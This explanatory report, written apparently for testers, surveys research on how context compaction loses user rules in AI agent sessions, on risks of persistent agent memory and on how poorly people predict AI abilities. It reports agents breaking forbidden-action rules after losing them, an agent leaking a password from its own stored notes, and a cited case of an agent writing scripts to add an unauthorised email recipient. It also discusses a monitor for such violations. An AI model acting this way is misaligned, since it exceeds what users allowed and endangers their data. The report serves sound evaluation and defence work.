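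The researchers ran 20 sessions up to the point of compaction and continued each one with five different phrases, such as "Keep going". The 100 clean records before compaction therefore come from only 20 independent runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The jump from 0 to 30 is still too large to be due to chance, but a tester copying this design should use the number of compactions as the sample size, not the number of continuations.

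### Which rules survive

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into long chats, sessions with tools, and research tasks. On average, only 17% of the rules survived compaction. This average gives equal weight to 24 combinations of compaction method and session type. Six of these used simple methods that keep only the last few turns or pick out individual words, and they kept almost nothing, as one would expect for a rule from the start of a session. Summaries by open models kept an average of 9%, while those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%, ranging from 7% in long chats to 98% in research tasks with the same prompt.

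Whether a rule survived also depended on its position. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, the summaries of tool sessions kept 36% of rules from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison. Stating a rule once at the beginning, a user's most natural approach, is therefore among the worst ways to make it last.

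Chen measured what agents do after a rule is gone from their context. In each test, an agent received a rule, worked on other things, and then got a request that the rule forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer when company policy allowed only internal recipients. The tests covered nine rules and seven models. With the full session in the context, the agents never broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rule 30% of the time, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. When agents were given no rule at all, they took the same actions 47% of the time.

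The agents never broke the rule when it survived the summary, but broke it 38% of the time when it did not. Both figures include some runs in which Chen deliberately tampered with the summaries, so they are only approximate for ordinary use. A separate check, which used three models to classify 81 episodes by whether the rule had survived, found similar rates of 0% and 40%.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for organisational rules, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emails in other languages, but only by 6 points for strong safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. This is probably because training has stored the safety norms in the weights, whereas a model cannot guess an organisation's spending limit. A tester who checked a compacted agent only with obviously dangerous requests would therefore find few violations.

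In a further experiment, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke an organisational rule in 15 runs of each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek agent | GLM agent | Claude agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. The GLM row supports this, but the DeepSeek row shows that the agent matters too, because violation rates with the same summariser ranged from 33% to 93% across agents. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries therefore changes how safe its agent is, even if it leaves the agent itself alone. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

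### What happens over many compactions

Most of these experiments use short or artificial sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026 as they worked for hours on realistic tasks. In one set of tasks, the agent had to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After each compaction, another model checked which rules were still in the summary.

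The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt contained an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

If every compaction independently kept two-thirds of the rules, the share left after ten would be

(2/3)^10 ≈ 2%

About 36% of the rules were actually left, so the losses cannot be independent. A rule that survives the first summary seems to be safer afterwards. The number of remaining rules fell from 2.08 at the first compaction to 1.07 at the tenth, which means each later compaction kept about 93% of them on average. This makes sense because a rule that was one line in a very long session is now one line in a short summary, where the model can easily copy it.

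Differences between models could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the runs use a model that keeps 95% of rules at each compaction and half use one that keeps 38%. On average, about two-thirds of the rules would remain after the first compaction and about 30% after ten, nearly all in the runs with the better model. The real models did differ this much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and its GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

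The average over all models is also misleading because the mix of models changes. The OpenAI models compacted far more often than Opus, so they make up more of the data at the tenth compaction than at the first, and this accounts for some of the apparent decline. Anyone choosing a model should look at that model's own results, particularly at the first compaction.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that task errors will grow faster than the number of compactions when each summary replaces the last, because a mistake in one summary distorts the next. A system that keeps the original text should avoid this because it can look up what it needs. Chen's agents, whose violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds, fit the first part of the prediction better than Salle's do. But neither study measured quite what the paper predicts, and an agent with only three rules cannot keep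 losing them at an increasing rate.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

An agent that has lost a rule does no harm unless the rule becomes relevant. The extra risk in a session is approximately

P(rule lost) × P(rule becomes relevant) × [P(broken if lost) − P(broken if kept)]

Chen's tests always ask for something forbidden, so the middle factor, the chance that the rule matters in a given session, is 1. If a summary loses the rule a third of the time, the rule matters in one session out of 50, and an agent without the rule breaks it in 38% of those sessions, then the extra risk is about one violation in 400 sessions. That is tolerable for a formatting rule but not for a rule about deleting customer records.

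Salle and colleagues found little direct evidence of harm. In the programming tasks, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it. In real coding sessions, the figures were 29% and 19%. Both differences are in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Of the 12 Opus runs that broke a rule, 10 had done so before any compaction.

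Wang and colleagues' test of 126 rules from real software projects is also somewhat reassuring. No summarisation method kept more than 28.6% of the rules, yet agents working from the summaries still chose the compliant option at least 80% of the time, compared with about 93% to 98% when the rule came after the summary. Many sensible rules describe what a competent agent would do anyway, so the dangerous ones to lose are those that such an agent would not guess.

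### Why task benchmarks hide the loss

Salle and colleagues varied the start of compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse, falling from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one of three benchmarks when it compacted early. Judging by these scores alone, compaction is nearly harmless for the other two models.

In most benchmarks, the goal is fixed, no user adds instructions, and the agent saves its work to disk. After compaction, the agent can recover most of what it needs by reading its own files, but those files don't contain a rule against using the internet.

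Real sessions show the same division. The researchers collected 269 instructions from 44 coding sessions with human users and checked whether the next summary kept each one. Overall, 81% were kept, but the summaries lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those about what to build. A finished feature is still visible in the code, whereas an untouched folder contains no sign that the user said to leave it alone.

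When the researchers gave zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average, so a success score can stay level while rule-breaking increases. These results don't prove that compaction caused the drop, because there were few violations and longer runs also offer more chances to break a rule.

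Safety benchmarks have not filled the gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of safety instructions during compaction as a risk that can arise without an attacker. It reviews 40 benchmarks and concludes that robustness is still effectively untested.

### Whether larger context windows solve the problem

If compaction deletes rules, they should survive in a context window large enough to avoid it. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run with a limit of 160,000 tokens, and twice with a limit of 380,000. Some models now have windows of a million tokens, which many sessions will never fill.

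But a larger window doesn't stop instructions from fading. The prohibitions Gamage tested failed within 35,000 tokens, and in a full session of 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b followed rules only 73% of the time. Li and colleagues cite evidence that refusal rates shift by 30% to 70% in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

When compaction finally happens, it also has more text to compress. Wang and colleagues tested cases where the user stated a rule once, at the start, without special emphasis. Summaries of 10,000-token tool sessions kept the rule up to about 90% of the time, but at 100,000 tokens no open model's summaries kept it more than 36% of the time. One reason may be that the summaries are hardly any longer for longer sessions. With OpenClaw's prompt, they averaged 533 tokens for the short sessions and 631 for the long ones.

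A larger window therefore means fewer compactions, each of which loses more. Ten small compactions that each independently kept 90% of the rules would leave 35% of them (0.9^10), about the same as one large compaction that kept 36%. Since rules that survive once seem more likely to survive again, frequent small compactions might keep more rules than one large one, but the researchers did not test this over whole sessions.

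Users also tend to give agents longer tasks as windows grow, and a session can lose its context in other ways. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes a case that OpenAI reported from its own work on 17 October 2026. After its context was reset during a task, an agent pursued an unrelated malicious email task. It wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message but never ran them.

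### Comparing the remedies

The table compares five remedies. The rows measure different things, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Study | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User restates the rule after compaction | Wang and colleagues | Deletions in 30% of sessions | 13% |
| Summariser gets an instruction to keep all rules | Wang and colleagues | 1% and 3% of rules kept (two models) | 25% and 38% |
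| Separate extractor collects the rules | Wang and colleagues | 1% to 12% of rules kept | 90% to 95% |
| Software pins the rule outside the summary | Chen | Violations in 30% of runs | 0% |
| Rule is in a protected system message | Chen | Violations in 40% of runs | 0% |

Users can restate a rule without special software, but they have to notice that compaction has happened. Giving the summariser better instructions helps but doesn't solve the problem, as was also true for the agents in Salle's study.

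The extractor is a small model that reads each of the user's messages as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list. The software puts this list after the summary at every compaction. With this list in place, the agents chose the compliant option 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it misses rules in a policy document or a tool's output. It was weakest on rules about actions, such as asking before sending a message, and kept 88% of them compared with 97% of preferences. If a user gives five rules and the extractor has an independent 93% chance of catching each one, it has only about a 70% chance of catching all five.

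Pinning stores the exact text of a rule separately and inserts it again after every compaction. In Chen's main test, agents with pinned rules committed no violations in 189 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. The pinned text took up only about 47 tokens. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the session. But the rule first has to be identified and written as a sentence that the software can quote. Extraction can supply that sentence, so the two methods complement each other, but the combination is only as reliable as the extraction.

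Some software never compacts the system message, so compaction can't delete a rule placed there. In Chen's tests, violations of the same rules rose by 50 points when the rules came from a user's message, 45 points when they came from a memory entry and 33 points when they came from a tool. An operator can put a company's standing policies in the system message, but a user who says "don't delete anything yet" halfway through a session normally can't add that instruction there.

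Buyers should also check which instructions their own software protects, because this varies. In a small test reported in *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, rulestack found that the main instruction file returned after all eight compactions, but the text of a skill (an optional set of instructions loaded earlier in the session) was missing after two. In Chen's main experiment, GLM-5.1 broke no rules, but when Chen repeated the test in existing agent frameworks, it broke rules in 70% of runs with one ready-made summariser.

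None of these remedies fully prevents fading. A pinned rule is close to the end of the text just after compaction, but it moves further back with every turn. Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 wore off in this way within three turns. Gamage suggests repeating rules before the point at which compliance drops below 50%, which was about turn 11 for Mistral Large 3. But the uncertainty range for that estimate ran from turn 5 to turn 17, and 50% is far too low a standard for a safety rule. For irreversible actions, it would be better for the software to repeat the rule just before the action or enforce it outside the model.

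Adding more rules is not a solution either. Chen found that adding 15 irrelevant rules to the relevant one caused no violations, but *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that models follow instructions less well as their number rises from 10 to 160. An extractor that saves every passing preference could therefore make a model less likely to follow the few rules that matter.

Protected rules can also become outdated. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Assunção, 2026) studied coding agents whose standing instruction files contained an old test command, location or procedure. In 732 runs, the agents followed the old instructions when these were relevant, sometimes even when the correct information was available elsewhere. They usually recovered from the resulting errors, but none corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

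## Testing the memory an agent keeps between sessions

The instruction files that Assunção tested are one form of persistent memory. Many agents also write their own notes about users, past decisions and methods that worked.

Testers have to check that an agent's memory drops outdated information as well as that it keeps what is still correct. When a meeting moves, for example, a memory store can hold both the old and new locations until something removes one of them, whereas a person who hears about the move normally stops believing the old one.

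### From writing a note to deleting it

The simplest memory is a folder of files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions, and Claude reads them when it needs them for a task. Other systems have several layers. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (9bow, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), lists four: full transcripts, selected notes, a wiki that links notes by subject, and a short text that the software loads at the start of every session. Between sessions, a process called "dreaming" corrects and reorganises them.

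An agent can introduce errors when it writes a note. It has to decide what is worth saving before it knows its next task, and it may save a guess as a fact. 9bow reports that unverified guesses hindered later work in Anthropic's experiments. The agent may also fail to record that a stored fact has changed. In tests in *MoM* (2026), the memory system Mem0 recorded only 8.6% of such changes, although it is meant for conversations rather than this kind of test.

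Summaries can introduce claims that nobody made. In an example from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one email promised an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another promised a colleague £25,000. The summary recorded these as a range for "European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Compaction errors are usually omissions, but this summary turned two individual cases into a general rule.

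Retrieval can miss the right note or return one that belongs to a different case. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six memory entries before each task. The right rule was among the six on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Al-Tawaha and colleagues illustrate the second fault with a medical assistant that answers one diabetic patient's question by retrieving another patient's records and copying details into the reply.

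Finally, the agent may not update or delete a record that has become false. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, recalls that his agent told him a vendor's approval was still pending a week after he had cleared it. Correcting one record may not be enough if others depend on it. If a company withdraws a supplier's approval, the agent should also remove any note saying that it can pay that supplier's invoices automatically. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) tests a system that follows these links between records. Without that step, the system's score on records at least three links away from the change fell from 75.1 to 17.9 out of 100. But *RECON* (2026) points out that an agent can also withdraw too much, since a conclusion may still have independent support after one piece of evidence fails.

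A tester who sees only the final answer cannot tell these faults apart. Existing benchmarks don't fully solve this. *Harness the Memory* (2026) examines four of them and finds that each covers only part of the process from writing a memory to deleting it.

### When remembering is worse than forgetting

Memory can help an agent a great deal. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent answered a series of database questions, each in a new session. It could save notes after seeing the right answer, and what it learned from one question could help with the next. According to 9bow, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it.

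In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when stored facts stop being true. Each run had four phases of 40 tasks, and success depended on choosing the right tool. After a stable phase and a phase with slight changes, they reversed the right choice without warning, then restored it in the last phase. The table gives average success during the reversal over 50 runs.

| Type of memory | Tasks solved |
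|---|---|
| Keeps every record (append-only) | 21.0% |
| Keeps the latest successful choice | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clears everything after a failure | 79.6% |
| Withdraws contradicted records (TEPA) | 95.0% |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because it kept supplying a choice that no longer worked. Overwriting did not help in this test because the system saved only successes, so the old choice stayed in memory until the agent happened to find a new one that worked.

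TEPA gives each record a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the current claim about that subject. It counts the observations that support the record (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the record's reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA moves a record to an archive if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, since a record with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions before TEPA withdrew it. A second rule therefore withdraws a record when its recent success rate falls below 34% over at least three outcomes, so two failures in three are enough. This fits the result, since 95% success over 40 tasks means two errors.

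The experiment was cleaner than real use because fixed scripts made the choices instead of a language model, and the keys were exact. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success during the reversal fell to 77.7%. They also had a language model answer questions about facts that had changed. TEPA and simply keeping the newest value both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) likewise found that keeping the newest value matched a more elaborate method on a standard benchmark, where few facts change back and forth.

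TEPA scored 4% on questions that required combining several facts, and append-only memory scored 8%. With a very long history, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory scored 35%. Withdrawing outdated records doesn't help an agent find and connect the remaining ones.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that the system retrieves an outdated record, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from records that are still true. Append-only memory is worse than none when

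ξ · η > b

If the system retrieves an outdated record half the time and the agent follows it 60% of the time, outdated records lower success by 30 percentage points. The memory is worth having only if the records that are still true raise success by more than that. In a test with changing user preferences, even TEPA with an added validation step only matched an agent without memory, because the current session already contained the newer feedback.

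Language models have trouble when old and new facts appear together. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model answered 37 of 100 questions correctly when it received the full history of changing facts, and 97 when it received only the current statement. The gap overstates what better software could achieve, because the researchers used the known answers to select the current statement and also changed the prompt.

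The number of notes is a poor measure of a memory's quality. Anthropic also had models play the video game Pokémon Red. By Lorica's account, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept only 10 and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, instead of information it could already see. It may also have played better for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that keeping fewer notes caused its progress.

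### How risk grows with stored history

A rise in violations over time doesn't show that memory is the cause, because the agent's work may also have changed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, from a period when the company was nearing collapse and its emails were becoming more sensitive. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory.

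To isolate the effect of memory, researchers replayed the first part of a series of interactions, froze the agent's memory, and asked the agent 40 test questions without saving the answers. They repeated the same questions after every 200 further interactions. They attributed an unsafe answer, such as one that leaked private information, to memory only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from a retrieved record. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

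The researchers compared eight memory designs on the Enron emails and in two simulations, a medical practice and a university registry, each with about 4,000 interactions. In the simulations, violation rates rose to roughly 30% to 50% as history grew for designs that searched widely through old records, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favoured recent records. Rates were lower on the Enron emails but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the rise, so the main cause was the amount of stored content, not its order.

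The researchers chose questions that had already caused a violation with at least one design, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. A random sample of ordinary questions showed the same trend at lower rates. With 40 questions, a measured rate of 30% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The measure counts violations that memory caused but not those it prevented.

Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have more violations than those that retrieved the original text. The eight designs also differed in other ways, so the evidence that summaries cause violations is weaker than the evidence that a growing history does. Still, the severance example gives a plausible mechanism. A wide search brings in records from unrelated situations, and a summary may already have mixed such records together.

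An agent that retrieves only recent records can miss a user's rule from six months ago that may still apply. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) found that filtering records by recency or relevance did worse in its tests than no filtering. Loading standing rules in every session and limiting retrieval only for ordinary facts is safer.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue used, and a similar platform called SecLaw. In each of 20 tasks, the agent could expose a password by following a note it had written earlier. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes to its memory. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw (only two tasks) and reached 30% on SecLaw. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour. The researchers suggest that the extra text weakened the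 effect of safety instructions, much as a long session does.

Because these violations depend on what the system retrieves, a monitor can look for them before the agent answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved records. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical simulation and 98.4% in the university simulation, but its other published scores imply that only about 54% and 40% of its warnings, respectively, were correct.

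False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. If 30% of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor flagged about 36% of the safe ones. At that false-alarm rate, if only 1% of requests led to a violation, fewer than 3% of warnings would be correct. The monitor could still be useful if a warning only made the software answer without the suspect record, but sending every warning to a person would be impractical.

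### A checklist and a worked example

Jiang and colleagues sort memory failures into types that can serve as a checklist. The example tests in the table are invented for an email agent. The last column gives the range of pass rates for five small open models, each tested on 24 scripted episodes of each type.

| Risk | Example test | Episodes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | A colleague's address changes, and the memory contains both addresses | 62–79% |
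| Conflicting records | Two notes name different approvers, and a rule determines which note counts | 58–83% |
| Leak between users or tasks | A client asks about prices after the agent has stored another client's discount | 4–42% |
| Reuse of a revoked record | A user withdraws a mailing list and later asks for a newsletter to go out | 62–88% |
| Decay of a constraint | "Don't email the press" comes long before a request to announce a product | 88–100% |

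They also describe, but do not yet score, a sixth type in which a summary turns incorrect or malicious content into an entry that looks reliable.

The models had at most about 7 billion weights, so the pass rates are weak evidence about leading systems. The standard scoring also counts a refusal as a failure, so a model that failed a leak episode didn't necessarily leak anything. The results still show why testers should report each type separately. The smallest model averaged 77.5% on a score that gives credit for each check passed, but it fully passed only 1 of 24 leak episodes. It was also the only model to obey all 24 constraints.

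A room-booking scenario in *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) is a good basis for a worked example. A calendar tool always returns the correct room, and only the agent's memory varies. The following trace is invented:

| Step | Event | Notes in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user says the Monday review is in Room A, and the agent saves this | Room A |
| 2 | Two weeks later, the user says it has moved to Room B, and the agent adds a note | Room A, Room B |
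| 3 | The user asks for invitations, and a memory search returns only the older note | Room A, Room B |
| 4 | The calendar tool returns Room B | Room A, Room B |
| 5 | The agent sends invitations for Room A and reports that it has sent them | Room A, Room B |

The agent's final message is true, so a test that checked only whether it had sent the invitations would pass. A test that also checked the room in the invitation would fail. The trace shows three faults: the agent left the old note active at step 2, the search returned the wrong note at step 3, and the agent relied on that note instead of a current source at step 5.

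To find out which repair is needed, the tester can repeat the last request with no notes, only the new note, only the old note, and both. If the agent books Room B without notes but Room A with only the old note, the memory caused the error. If it books the right room when it sees both notes, better retrieval might be enough. But an agent that follows an old note over the calendar needs a rule that the calendar takes priority, because otherwise it will fail again whenever a room changes and nobody tells it.

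### Rules for writing and deleting memories

An attacker can also tamper with stored notes, so the operator should decide who may write each kind of record. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which agents can only read a company's shared store but can write to separate stores for each user. This keeps one agent's mistaken note out of the shared store.

The amount of evidence an agent needs before it saves a record should depend on what the record is for. TEPA waits for three supporting observations before it proposes a new record, which is sensible for a guess about which tool works best. But a user's instruction never to delete files without asking should take effect the first time the user gives it. The agent should label its own guesses as unverified until it has checked them.

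Each memory also needs a source and a date. Anthropic's system logs which agent and session a memory came from, so an operator who discovers a faulty session can find the memories it produced. To find conclusions that other agents later drew from those memories, the operator also needs a record of which memories depend on which.

A record's expiry date can depend on how quickly that type of fact changes. If 2% of records about room bookings become false each week, the probability that a record is still true after t weeks is 0.98^t. This falls to about 59% after half a year, and the agent would have to check each record about every five weeks to keep it above 90%. Permissions can expire in the same way, since the agent usually only has to ask again. A prohibition should remain until someone with the authority to lift it does so, because the user could lose their data if the agent forgets it.

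Correcting a memory and erasing it need different procedures. Keeping the old version helps with corrections. TEPA archives withdrawn records so that people can inspect them. According to kenhuangus, Anthropic's dreaming process writes a new memory store and leaves the original unchanged, so that a person can review the result. But if a patient asks a clinic to erase a diagnosis, the old versions, transcripts and summaries may all still contain it.

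A tester can check erasure by giving the agent a unique, invented fact, letting it write notes and summaries that use the fact, and then requesting the fact's deletion. The tester should then search for the fact in every layer of memory, as well as in the agent's files and tool logs, and ask the agent questions it could answer only by using the fact. The search is worth repeating after restoring a backup, which can bring back a deleted record.

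## Predicting the failures that tests do not cover

Testers can check for failures they have thought of, such as a restored backup bringing back a deleted record. Other failures will occur in cases nobody thought to test, and whoever approves the system has to guess how it will behave in them. People usually guess by assuming it will behave like a person with the same test results.

### From hard problems to easy ones

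A colleague who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add two numbers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why such inferences work for people. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it meets this condition:

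if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who answers all the keystone questions correctly must then have the right interpretation. A short exam can show this because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example reveals the mistake.

A language model may have interpretations outside F_h, and some of these could agree with f* on the whole exam but differ from it elsewhere, just as many functions can fit the same training data. To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when producing an example, 40% when editing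 one, and about 27% when judging whether an example fitted the concept. (The paper gives 0.55 for judging because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1.) In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

The experiment has no human comparison group. The researchers only give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and still misjudge an example. The results show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept, but not how much weaker it is than a correct definition from a person.

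### What people expect after seeing an answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, directly measured how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks.

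Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, but a small language model trained on the judgements could predict which pairs would, with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted more revisions after a wrong answer than after a right one.

The researchers then used this trained model to estimate what people would believe about eight real language models, and scored those beliefs:

score = y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

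Here y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong, b is the probability people assigned to the answer being right, and α is the relative weight on wrong answers. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on a model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). For a user with a 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569 out of a possible 1. For a user with a 99% threshold, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392.

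Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. However, the gap at 99% is very small and comes from only 500 question pairs. The absolute scores are more informative. At this threshold, the score is close to people's average doubt, 1 − b, about wrong answers, so they would have given a wrong answer slightly more than a 60% chance of being right, whichever of the eight models produced it.

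Users can get more errors from a better model if they overestimate what it can do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands A's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets no errors. The same user assumes that B can do all of mathematics and gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. B gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong, although it is at least as good as A on every question.

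Other experiments point to the same habit. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people expect problems that are hard for people to be hard for an AI too. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were substantially closer to the choices of human participants than to GPT-4o's real choices.

Experience does not reliably correct these expectations. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The quality of their joint work depended only on which model they used. Changes in their impressions of the model depended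 on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. Task performance did not predict these changes.

Asking a model to explain its answers hardly helps people predict its behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% with them, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

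### Errors on easy tasks

The human inference would still work if the same things were hard for models as for people. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, using addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They rated each question by the percentage of people they would expect to fail it, and tried 15 ways of phrasing each task.

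Questions that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too, so human intuition was useful for ranking questions by difficulty. But it did not identify a level of difficulty below which the models were safe to rely on. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Newer models also declined to answer less often, and in many cases gave wrong answers where older models had declined. People checking the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers as right. Errors by both the model and the checker were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

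Researchers call this uneven ability "jagged". In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They chose these examples to illustrate the unevenness, so the collection is not evidence of how often such errors occur.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments by Vafa, Zhou or Mancoridis in full on the leading models of late 2026, and these models may no longer make the particular errors those experiments found. Evidence from newer models suggests that performance is still uneven, though some of the unevenness follows a pattern. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect scores, with the remaining errors concentrated in questions that involved probability calculations or changing scientific knowledge. A reviewer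 could plausibly have predicted that both kinds of question would cause errors.

### The case that human concepts mislead

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that people's intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over between tasks are "dramatically off the mark" because AI systems and people produce that behaviour through different processes. Training data mostly record what people wrote or did, and contain much less of the thinking behind it, such as noticing that a plan is failing and switching to another. A model trained on these data can therefore produce work similar to a person's without the abilities that make the person's work reliable.

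When asked to write a web application for practising three chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate, three leading models of late 2025 could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but the positions they put on it were often illegal. A novice programmer might struggle to build the board but would probably check that the puzzles worked. In a separate session, the coding agent Claude Code kept using the same failing approach after repeated feedback, even though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions.

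The invisible image features that Ilyas and colleagues found give this position further support, since people have no concepts for them.

Nobody has directly tested the explanation offered by Mineault and colleagues, because nobody has yet trained a large model on the records of human thinking that they propose to collect. If it is correct, abilities should be least reliable where both training data and tests are scarce, so a reviewer can still ask which parts of a job leave few written traces. The researchers also acknowledge that other machine-learning systems have become notably better at predicting when models will succeed.

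### Better measures

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for that progress. GPT-4o followed written instructions to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science, as well as how unusual a question is. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

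These ratings explain results that look contradictory. One 14-billion-weight model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a well-known set of mathematics problems, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of 0 to 2, while a typical OlymMATH Hard problem requires about 4 or even 5.

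The researchers then trained a simple program to predict, from the ratings alone, whether each of 15 models would answer a given question correctly. Its AUC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average accuracy gives an AUC of 0.5, because every question gets the same predicted chance of success.

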